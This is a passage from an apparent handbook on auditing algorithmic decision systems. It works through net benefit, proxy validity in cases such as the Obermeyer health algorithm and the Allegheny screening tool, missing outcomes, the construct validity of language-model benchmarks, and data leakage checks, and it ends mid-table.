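Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible when the data has no plausible connection to the thing to be predicted. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to infer criminality from people's faces "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied that the only plausible link between appearance and crime comes from bias in the category of "criminality" itself. Such a model might still do well in a test. If the "criminals" in its data are people whom the police arrested, it may simply have learned whom the police tend to arrest. More photographs or a better algorithm would not fix that problem.

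A task is practically impossible when a connection may exist but the developers cannot get the data they need. Raji and colleagues argue that this applies to many predictive policing tools, which would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen. Victims report some crimes more than others, and police find more crime where they patrol more. IBM had similar trouble with cancer care. It trained one tool on invented patients, and it produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In a project with MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, IBM's software had difficulty extracting treatment timelines from doctors' fragmented notes. MD Anderson cancelled the work after spending $62 million.

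Practical impossibility can be temporary. Current language models read messy notes far better than IBM's software did, although no model can recover a treatment that nobody wrote down. An auditor in 2026 should therefore not reject a similar project just because IBM failed.

The auditor can start by asking the developer why the inputs should carry any information about the outcome, and whether anyone has recorded the true outcome. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studies why organisations abandon AI projects. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations on vessels, but had trouble finding reliable records of the offenders and dropped the project while still defining the problem. The developers of a criminality-prediction algorithm abandoned it only after they had built it.

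A simple test can also show that a tool has no real basis. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reports an experiment on Retorio, which assesses job candidates on video. Retorio scored the same video much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

Many social outcomes can be predicted to some extent, but not easily. Some crimes, for example, are committed on impulse. Wang and colleagues note that there is often no agreement on how accurate a model of such outcomes has to be. They cite a paper on HireVue's hiring tools that reports AUCs between 0.68 and 0.81 and treats anything above 0.60 as fairly good, without evidence for that threshold. The AUC alone can't establish whether a model is accurate enough, because it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

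### What the errors cost, and whom

Suppose the benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, and 200 of them (2%) are fraudulent. Its model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 160 of the fraudulent claims and misses 40. It also flags 980 (10%) of the 9,800 honest claims. This means that 160 of its 1,140 flags are correct, a precision of 14%. As at the country clinic, false alarms outnumber real cases because the event is rare.

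A precision of 14% may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a request for a missing payslip. Michigan's MIDAS system did far more harm when it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Raji and colleagues describe one of those accused, Brian Russell, a father of two. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, puts the trade-off into one number. The agency first chooses *t*, the chance of fraud at which an investigation becomes worthwhile. At exactly that chance, the expected gain from catching a fraud equals the expected harm to an honest claimant:

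*t* × gain = (1 − *t*) × harm

The harm of one false flag is therefore *t*/(1 − *t*) times the gain from catching one fraud. If *n* is the number of claims, TP the number of frauds flagged and FP the number of honest claims flagged, then:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

If the agency sets *t* at 0.1, a false flag does one-ninth as much harm as catching a fraud does good. The net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098 × 1/9, or about +0.005, which is as good as catching 51 frauds in 10,000 claims without flagging any honest claimants. If *t* is 0.2, a false flag does a quarter as much harm as catching a fraud does good. The net benefit is then 0.016 − 0.098 × 0.25, or −0.0085, so the agency would do better to investigate nobody.

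Whether the tool passes depends on how heavily an agency weighs a false accusation. The tool's benefits and harms balance when *t* equals its precision, 0.14. An agency that prefers a *t* of 0.2 could raise the model's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then have to measure sensitivity and specificity again.

The choice of *t* is a value judgement, and the people who would keep the savings should not make it alone. A manager might see an investigation as two hours of an officer's time, while a claimant might see it as weeks without money. Like the hospital with its numerical limits, the agency should agree on a value or range before anyone sees the results.

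Net benefit also counts all false flags equally, so it would not show whether most of the 980 honest people lived in the same few streets. The auditor needs a separate list of who could be harmed and how. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends drawing up this list for one use of the system at a time, in non-technical discussions that include affected communities.

### Comparison with the alternatives

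A positive net benefit shows only that the model is better than doing nothing. The agency may have cheaper or fairer ways to find fraud. Suppose its officers now pick 500 claims by judgement and find that 60 are fraudulent. Suppose also that a simple rule that flags any claim whose stated income contradicts tax records would pick out 300 claims, 90 of them fraudulent.

| Option | Frauds caught | Honest claims investigated | Net benefit at *t* = 0.1 | Net benefit at *t* = 0.2 |
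|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Officers' judgement | 60 | 440 | +0.0011 | −0.0050 |
| Simple rule | 90 | 210 | +0.0067 | +0.0038 |
| Model | 160 | 980 | +0.0051 | −0.0085 |
| Investigate everybody | 200 | 9,800 | −0.0889 | −0.2250 |

The simple rule has a higher net benefit than the model at both values of *t*, and a claimant can understand and challenge it. The model catches more fraud than any other option except investigating everybody, and at *t* = 0.1 it clearly beats the officers. But it would overtake the rule only if the agency thought an investigation worthwhile at a chance of fraud below about 8%. Even that comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the model.

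Simple rules often do well on real data too. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending, had access to 137 features. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a linear model with two features was nearly as accurate. They also mention that FICO, the credit-scoring company, chose simpler regression models after finding that complex ones performed only slightly better. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to test a rule with two or three inputs on the same data.

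Sometimes the best alternative is to spend the money on more staff. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares improving prediction with expanding the capacity to screen people. Its "prediction-access ratio" is the gain from screening more people divided by the gain from predicting more accurately. An agency should expand screening if this ratio is higher than the cost of expanding screening divided by the cost of improving prediction.

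In the simplest version of their model, outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population, can screen a fifth, and has predictions that explain 25% of the variation in outcomes. The formula implies that it will find about 44% of the worst-off fifth. Improving the predictions to explain 45% of the variation would raise that to about 54%, while doubling the number of people screened would raise it to about 69%. The extra screening gains more than twice as much, so it is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much.

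Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Better prediction has the advantage mainly when a system explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it. However, they assume that screening somebody who does not need help is harmless, which is reasonable for an offer of job support but untrue of a fraud investigation.

### The case against predictive optimization

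Wang and colleagues think "predictive optimization" should have to overcome a presumption against its use. They define it as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but a model used to send police patrols to certain areas doesn't, because it isn't used to make decisions about individuals. The benefits agency's model also falls strictly outside the definition, because it looks for fraud that has already happened, but several of the objections to predictive optimization still apply to it.

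The argument starts from what developers promise, which is usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues describe seven flaws that undermine those promises:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision;
- the recorded outcome that a model predicts may differ from what the decision-maker cares about;
- the people in the training data may differ from those the model will score;
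- social outcomes are hard to predict accurately;
- when groups have different base rates, a calibrated model cannot in general give them equal false positive rates;
- a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save;
- people learn to game the score.

These flaws come from the ordinary steps of building such a system, so Wang and colleagues expect them to recur and argue that technical fixes cannot remove them. To test this, they reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight important ones, including COMPAS, HireVue's hiring platform and a county tool that screens reports of child maltreatment. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to answer 27 questions before deployment.

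The grid's 56 results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Wang and colleagues chose eight systems that were consequential and well documented, so the sample is not representative. "Partial" evidence can mean research on a similar product or the researchers' own reasoning, and all seven entries for Velogica, a life insurance tool, are partial. The grid also shows whether a flaw is present, but not how much damage it does.

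A more serious objection is that human decisions may be worse. Judges and caseworkers are inconsistent, expensive and sometimes biased, and they rarely have to state their goals precisely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they mostly measure the systems against their developers' promises, and a tool could fall well short of those promises and still treat people better than the officials it replaces.

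The evidence on bail is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately and fairly as COMPAS did. But *Compounding Injustice* describes work by Jung and colleagues (2017), who used bail to argue that simple regression-based rules can greatly improve on human decisions. Together, these results support short, public formulas more than they support complex models or unaided judgement.

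The burden of proof should still fall on the developer when a government imposes serious consequences on people who cannot go elsewhere, as in pretrial detention. Wang and colleagues ask for less justification when the stakes are low, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. But an agency that rejects a model because of its errors should also measure the errors of its own staff. Otherwise, under a presumption against models, bad human decisions will not get the same scrutiny.

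Some objections remain even if the model does best in every comparison. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. It would still help courts detain people for crimes they have not committed, and people have long debated whether that is ever just. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agency rationing something scarce could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard instead of using a model, but they add that lotteries may not suit decisions such as bail.

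### Who sets the purpose

Each step so far depends on choices that somebody made before the auditor arrived, such as what counts as a benefit and which alternatives deserve a comparison. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit which takes the objective for granted can make an unequal policy look respectable. Their main example is a US health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. They propose four questions:

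- *Who defined the problem?* The audit should name who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation.
- *Who controls the system?* As well as guaranteeing access, a public body's contract should allow it to switch supplier or shut the system down without losing essential data.
- *Who receives the benefits and bears the errors?* An agency's savings may come from passing paperwork, delays and appeals on to claimants.
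- *Who can contest the decision?* People need a way to correct their data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy.

The first question matters because a statistical audit gives auditors no reason to ask who rejected the alternatives. The fourth is the easiest to check against records. In the UK's English-test scandal, 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but Raji and colleagues report that only a fraction of those 3,600 won by disproving the cheating allegation. An auditor who checked only that an appeals process existed would have missed how hard it was to challenge the voice evidence.

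The power test is a proposal from a short opinion article and has no pass mark, so an auditor would have to turn each question into a criterion, for example that the agency can end the contract within six months and keep its records. Ragnedda and Ruiu want to add the questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews. This is sensible because a public body still has bargaining power at that stage. They also want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before deployment. The EU AI Act only encourages such participation in its fundamental-rights assessments "where appropriate".

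### Deciding whether to proceed

Organisations often reach this decision late or never make it explicitly. Chappidi and Singh identified 91 abandoned AI systems in a public incident database. Developers or users dropped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. The database mostly covers systems that were already public, so it exaggerates how late projects end.

For that reason, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects, many of which ended before deployment. The most common reasons were development problems, limited resources and organisational difficulties. Ethical concerns came up much less often than in the public cases. Few respondents had any formal process for deciding whether to build a system. In five other cases, the organisation carried on with a project that respondents thought it should have stopped. One respondent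 had warned about invented output in a tool for extracting details from leases, but the client preferred an AI solution.

Existing toolkits give limited help. Most assume that somebody has already decided to build the system, according to research by Kawakami and colleagues that Chappidi and Singh quote. NIST's Map function is an exception. Kim and colleagues provide interview questions about the earliest stage of a project, starting with whether its leaders formally assessed the system's value. But their questions about technical feasibility and non-AI alternatives are optional follow-ups, to be asked if time permits, and a purpose check should make them compulsory.

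*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a more demanding process for city governments. Before any design work, the city agrees on a definition of the problem and limits on what the system may decide, and lists the values that people dispute. The system then starts as a pilot, with public notice and only for approved uses. To continue after the pilot, the city needs a report on where errors cluster, whether anyone broke the limits and what the public discussion of disputed values concluded. This would take far longer than a checklist, so it makes most sense for systems that can seriously harm people.

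Whatever process an agency uses, it should record the decision in writing and name the person responsible for it. The auditor should recommend stopping if the use is unlawful, if nobody can explain why the data would reveal the outcome, or if a simpler option does better at the agreed value of *t*. A pilot is appropriate when the main uncertainty is about performance. It should have an end date and a required result so that it does not become permanent by default.

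Stopped projects also tend to return. Many of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey expected their organisation to revisit the idea, for instance when staff had more time. A decision to stop should therefore state the conditions for reopening the project. On the figures above, the benefits agency should adopt the income rule and not build the model. It could reconsider if a new version of the model had a higher net benefit than the rule on recent claims, at a value of *t* that claimants' representatives had helped to set.

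## Checking whether the system predicts the right thing

A system with a sound purpose can still predict the wrong thing if its training data measures something else. If the benefits agency builds its fraud model after all, the developers will need thousands of past claims marked as fraudulent or honest, but no database records whether a claimant lied. The closest substitute is the agency's list of claims on which it later demanded money back. That list includes claims from people who misread a form and claims where a clerk miscalculated the payment. A model trained on it would predict repayment demands, but officers would read its scores as predictions of fraud.

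A model's target variable is the recorded quantity that developers train it to predict. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to. To check construct validity, the auditor writes out each step from the project's goal to the final decision and looks for places where the meaning changes. The table shows this check for the agency and for two real US systems: a commercial algorithm that picks patients for extra care, and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect.

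| Step | Benefits agency | Health algorithm | Allegheny tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop paying dishonest claims | Help the patients who would benefit most | Protect children |
| Concept | Deliberate deceit | Need for care | Danger to the child |
| Target variable | Agency demanded money back | Medical spending over a year | Removal from home within two years |
| Score | Chance of a repayment demand | Percentile of predicted spending | 1 to 20 for each child |
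| Decision | Officer investigates the claim | Top 3% identified for the programme | Screener decides whether to investigate the family |

In all three columns, the biggest change is between the concept and the target variable. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests a good way to find it. The auditor asks what the developers would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future, then compares that with the outcomes in the data. The agency would ask whether a claimant knowingly gave false information. The auditor should also ask for whom the oracle's answer and the recorded outcome would differ most. Here, that is probably people with irregular earnings, who make more honest mistakes.

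### Validity, value alignment and reliability

Coston and colleagues group the conditions for using a predictive system under three headings. Validity means the system predicts what it is supposed to predict, with acceptable accuracy in real use as well as in development. Value alignment means its goals and behaviour fit the values of the people it affects, such as fairness and privacy. Reliability means its results are consistent across users, occasions and conditions.

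They treat validity as a prerequisite for fairness. Suppose the agency shows that its model makes equally few errors for every ethnic group. If an "error" is a wrong prediction of a repayment demand, the result is weak evidence about how often the agency suspects honest people. Validity also requires reliability, since a score that varied wildly could not be valid, but reliability is not enough. The model could give the same claim the same score every time and still confuse mistakes with lies.

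### Four tests of a proxy

Construct validity has several aspects, and an auditor can test four of them with modest resources.

A measure has face validity if it appears on inspection to capture the intended concept. To check this, the auditor describes the target variable to fraud officers and claimants' advisers and asks for cases where it would be wrong. If they immediately mention clerks' errors, the target lacks face validity. Coston and colleagues call this a very weak requirement because meeting it is hardly any evidence for a measure, though failing to meet it is good evidence against one.

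For convergent validity, the auditor compares the target with a second measure of the same concept taken at the same time. For example, the auditor could take 100 files that the agency's data marks as fraud, hide the marks, mix in other files so that the marks can't be guessed, and ask two experienced officers to judge whether each claimant lied. If they found deceit in only 55 of the 100 marked files, nearly half of the "fraud" in the training data would be something else. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, made this kind of comparison for the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a child-welfare assessment that more than 30 US states have adopted. Its scores did not match what the caseworkers who used it had written in their notes about family risk. A mismatch doesn't show which measure is wrong, and two measures that agree may share the same fault.

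A measure has discriminant validity if it does not simply track some other concept. Psychologists have struggled to show this for tests of social intelligence, because the scores correlate highly with measures of mental alertness. At the agency, the auditor could take claims that the officers judged honest and compare how often the agency demanded money back from claimants with one employer and from those with several. If the rates were 3% and 15%, the target would partly measure how complicated the paperwork was.

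To have predictive validity, a measure must forecast a different but related outcome later. The agency could have separate inspectors examine a random sample of next year's claims, then check whether they find more deceit among claimants with high scores than among those with low scores. A high AUC against repayment demands does not establish predictive validity, because it measures only how well the model predicts its own target.

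### Medical cost as a proxy for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one used nationwide. The researchers had its inputs, scores and target variable, and the patients' later health records, access that outside researchers rarely get.

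Their main sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

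The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If *R* is the score and *Y* is what happened afterwards, the score is unbiased in this sense when the average outcome is the same for both groups:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compares Black and White patients with the same risk score on two outcomes. The algorithm did well when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scores. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost would have passed it.

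It failed when health was the outcome. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

The two results are compatible because Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but obstacles such as transport, work and distrust of doctors can still keep people from getting care. If two patients are equally ill, a perfect predictor of cost must give a lower score to the one who will receive less treatment, so a more accurate model would not have helped.

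To show the size of the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation swapped patients based on their actual health, information no algorithm would have in advance.

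The researchers measured the effect of changing the target in a separate experiment. They trained three new models, each with a different target but otherwise in the same way, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
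|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. This is a smaller change than in the simulation, but it came from a real model. The top group also accounted for less of the total cost, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money. The choice of target therefore depends on the health system's goal, and an auditor should require the health system to state that goal before comparing models.

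Doctors' review did little to correct the problem. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

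The new target is better but still a proxy. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, so patients who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The programme also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which the study did not test.

### Rearrest and removal from home

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but their data shows only whether the police made another arrest. Suppose 1,000 people return from prison to each of two districts, and 200 in each reoffend. If the police catch half of the offenders in the first district, which is heavily patrolled, and a quarter in the second, the records will show 100 rearrests in the first and 50 in the second. A perfectly calibrated model of rearrest would then give people in the first district a 10% risk and those in the second 5%, although both groups reoffend equally often.

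Coston and colleagues cite evidence of racial disparities in arrests for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates. Some developers count only arrests that lead to a conviction. This removes some mistaken arrests but still misses offenders the police never caught. Arrests and convictions are also a poor check on each other, since both depend on where the police look.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has a similar weakness, but its developers have tested the proxy against outside evidence. Staff at the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) have used the tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), early in the work the developers looked for factors that predicted either a new report about the child or placement in foster care. Coston and colleagues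 explain the trade-off between these targets. The county can observe new reports for every child, but people report poor families and families of colour more often, whatever the true risk. Placement is a more serious event, but the county can observe it only for children whose cases it investigates.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited a version of the tool used in 2021, with the county's data and the model's weights. Its paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, objects that the tool predicts the agency's own later actions and can influence them. A high score leads to an investigation, which makes removal possible, and a removal then counts as a correct prediction.

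The ACLU also raises, in effect, a problem of discriminant validity. The model used records of whether anyone in a household had ever been eligible for certain public benefits. At least one of these markers applied to 97% of reported households with a Black member and 80% of other households. Some of the score may therefore reflect poverty and contact with public services instead of danger.

The developers tested the tool on individual children, but under the rules that the ACLU examined, one child with a score of 18 or more could make the whole household "high risk". Scores of 18 to 20 cover roughly the top 15% of children. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children scored in that range would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings' scores are probably similar, so the real figure would be lower, but accuracy for individual children would still be a poor guide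 to accuracy for households. The rule labelled 33% of Black households high risk and 20% of others, and household size did not explain the difference.

The developers reply that placement in foster care is "a reasonable proxy for child harm". To support this, they linked the county's reports with records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* describes the study, which covered 47,305 children. Among children with the highest 5% of scores, 14.5% had hospital treatment for an injury, compared with 4.9% in the lowest-scoring half. For injuries from abuse, the rates were 2.0% and 0.2%. The researchers also tested whether high scores simply identified children who go to hospital more, and found no association between scores and cancer treatment.

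This is good evidence of predictive validity, and few developers of rearrest models can offer anything similar. The reports also date from before the tool's launch, so its scores could not have caused the pattern. But 98 in 100 of the highest-scoring children had no recorded abuse injury, and injuries are a poor measure of long-term neglect. Poverty could also raise both the scores and the injury rates. An auditor should repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison by checking injury rates for Black and White children with the same score. The developers found the tool particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children and concluded that the system may be under-protecting them. Alternatively, some Black children may score highly for reasons unrelated to danger.

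Supporters also point to results since the launch. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) found lower removal rates after investigations and smaller differences between Black and White children, although other changes in policy and practice may have contributed. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case opening and removal. Two of those three researchers helped to develop it. These findings matter for deciding whether to keep the tool, but they don't settle whether removal is a good proxy for danger, because a tool can reduce disparities without predicting the right thing.

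Call screeners may also need a different prediction. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research that found a mismatch between the tool's target and the screeners' objective. Screeners have to consider whether a child is in danger now, while the score concerns removal over two years. They relied more on their understanding of the family's situation than on the predicted risk.

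The county describes the score inconsistently. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. An auditor should report the second description as inaccurate, because a screener or parent who reads it would not know that the model predicts an official decision.

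### People whose outcomes nobody recorded

Even a good target variable may be missing for many of the people a system scores. A court can observe rearrest before trial only for defendants it released. Suppose it releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and the police rearrest 120 of them, or 20%. If the court had released everyone, the rearrest rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 400 were rearrested, to 52%, if all of them were.

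The people missing from the data are rarely a random sample. Suppose judges detain most defendants with several previous arrests but release a few whose employers vouch for them in court. Those few stay out of trouble, and the data includes their arrests but not their employers' support. A model trained on released defendants would give too little weight to previous arrests and underestimate the risk for everyone else with the same history. Testing it on other released defendants would not reveal the error.

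The same problem affects fairness results. Coston and colleagues describe research on consumer loans in which gaps in predictive performance between groups looked much smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. In data on New York police stops, a model could have equal error rates across groups among the people stopped but unequal rates among the city's residents.

In child welfare, the decision also changes the outcome. An investigation may lead to help that keeps a child safe, and the data will then show a good result for a family that was in serious trouble. A model trained on this data may recommend against investigating similar families, who then get no help. The screener needs to know what would happen without an investigation, so the target variable has to reflect that.

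The auditor should start by counting the missing outcomes and finding out who decided which cases to observe. If the data includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, statistical methods can estimate performance for the whole population. That is a strong assumption, and it would be false in the earlier example of the employer in court. Another method uses something that affects the decision but has no other effect on the outcome, such as the chance assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges. If neither method is possible, the auditor can at least report a range, such as the 12% to 52% above.

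The benefits agency can solve this more simply by investigating a small random sample of claims regardless of their scores, whereas a court could not reasonably release defendants at random. Officers find fraud only in the claims they investigate, so without such a sample the agency could not know that 200 of its 10,000 claims were fraudulent. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 20 frauds.

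### Language-model benchmarks

Developers of language models usually measure ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is also a proxy for ability. A company may report a result on school mathematics problems as evidence of "reasoning" when a buyer wants to know how the model will handle very different work.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522, and had 29 expert reviewers make the final selection. The reviewers recorded each benchmark's definition of the ability it was meant to measure, its choice of tasks, its scoring method and the support for its claims.

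About 78% of the papers defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took their tasks only from easily available data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many reported differences could be due to chance. Just over half (53%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the starting point for a convergent test.

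Some of these judgements are uncertain. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies released without peer review. Even so, the gaps are too large for an auditor to assume that a published benchmark measures what its name suggests.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. Its creators present it as a test of informal reasoning, but a model also needs to read carefully and do arithmetic, so a wrong answer may come from a failure in any of the three. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school problems, but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning. Leaked test questions may also have raised scores over time, and an auditor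 has to check for this fault in the test data separately.

Combining many benchmarks does not necessarily solve the problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines statistical methods that infer a few underlying abilities from a large set of scores. The "abilities" that existing methods found were often stand-ins for model size, a failure of discriminant validity. Kearns proposed a method that accounts for size separately and allows for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that predicts from a few numbers summarizing a model's known benchmark scores.

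Suppose a vendor offers the city hospital a language model to summarise doctors' letters, and cites its score on a medical licensing exam. Doctors can judge whether the exam questions resemble the task. The auditor can then have several models summarise 100 of the hospital's letters and ask doctors to mark the errors without telling them which model wrote each summary. If the models with the best exam scores don't also make the fewest errors, the hospital should ignore the exam result and choose a model based on the marked summaries.

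## Checking the data, the tests and the code

Developers can choose a good target variable and still build the model badly. They may train it on faulty records, or test it on cases it has already seen. The deployed software may calculate something other than what they designed. An auditor checks the data, then the tests, then the code. The data come first because errors there affect every test result.

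| Step | What the auditor needs to find out | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the records came from, whether the labels are right, and which records or people are missing | The raw records and the query that extracted them; a definition of every field; instructions to whoever labelled the data; a list of excluded records, with reasons |
| Tests | Whether the test resembles real use | An identifier and date for every training and test record; the code that split them; results for every model the developers tried |
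| Code | Whether the running software follows its specification, and whether the specification follows the law or policy | The specification and its legal basis; the code and settings of the live version; the change history; a way to run test cases on the live system |

A careful developer will already have much of this. For example, Princeton University's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* asks researchers to identify the exact dataset and code behind a result, and the population their claim is about.

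### Origin, labels and gaps

To check where the data came from, the auditor can pick 200 of the city hospital's training records at random and look up the same appointments in the booking system. This requires the raw records, which organisations don't always hand over willingly. Idaho, for example, told the American Civil Liberties Union that its formula for disability assistance was a trade secret. Raji and colleagues report that the corrupt data behind it came to light only after a court in a class action ordered the state to disclose the formula.

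Public datasets need the same tracing, because people copy, merge and rename them. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audited the three public collections of brain scans that dominate research on automated tumour detection. It found 82.9% of one collection inside another, although researchers have used the two as separate datasets. The creator of the larger collection had also noted that the gliomas (a type of brain tumour) in the smaller one were labelled incorrectly.

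Label errors matter most when the outcome is rare. Suppose the city hospital's clerks record every missed appointment correctly but mark 2% of kept appointments as missed. With 900 kept appointments, that adds 18 false records to the 100 real ones, so 15% of the "missed" labels are wrong. At the country clinic, where patients keep 980 appointments and miss 20, the same 2% adds about 20 false records, so about half of the "missed" labels are wrong. An auditor with limited time should therefore check more labels from the rare class.

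Blank fields matter most when they are related to the outcome. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 city records lack a phone number, and patients missed 30 of those appointments. If the developers delete the incomplete records, the remaining 900 contain 70 misses, and the rate falls from 10% to 7.8%. The developers have then neither trained nor tested the model on a group that misses 30% of its appointments. (The booking desk couldn't have phoned those patients anyway, which somebody should have noticed during the purpose check.)

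Some people are missing from the data. If the developers used only patients with a year of booking history, they left out everyone who had recently moved to the city. The auditor should compare the people in the data with everyone the model will score, by age, area, language and length of registration, and ask the developers to explain any large difference.

### Rebuilding the test

Developers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest, which stands in for future cases. An auditor should rebuild this split from the raw records. This requires the developers' code and the random seed, the number that makes a random split repeatable. If the model's score on the rebuilt test set differs from the reported score, the auditor needs an explanation before relying on either.

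Even without the data, the auditor can check whether the reported figures are compatible. If patients miss 100 of 1,000 appointments, a model that predicts missed appointments with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity must have an accuracy of 87%. A report that gives 92% instead must contain an error. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes a similar check by Fazekas and Kovács, who audited 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing and found inconsistent figures in about 30% of them.

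The main problem to look for in the rebuilt test is data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how the data was collected, sampled or prepared, and identifies eight types.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen at the hospital | Check |
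|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Developers report the score on the training appointments | Compare record identifiers |
| Preparing training and test data together | They fill in blanks using averages from all the records | Read the order of steps in the code |
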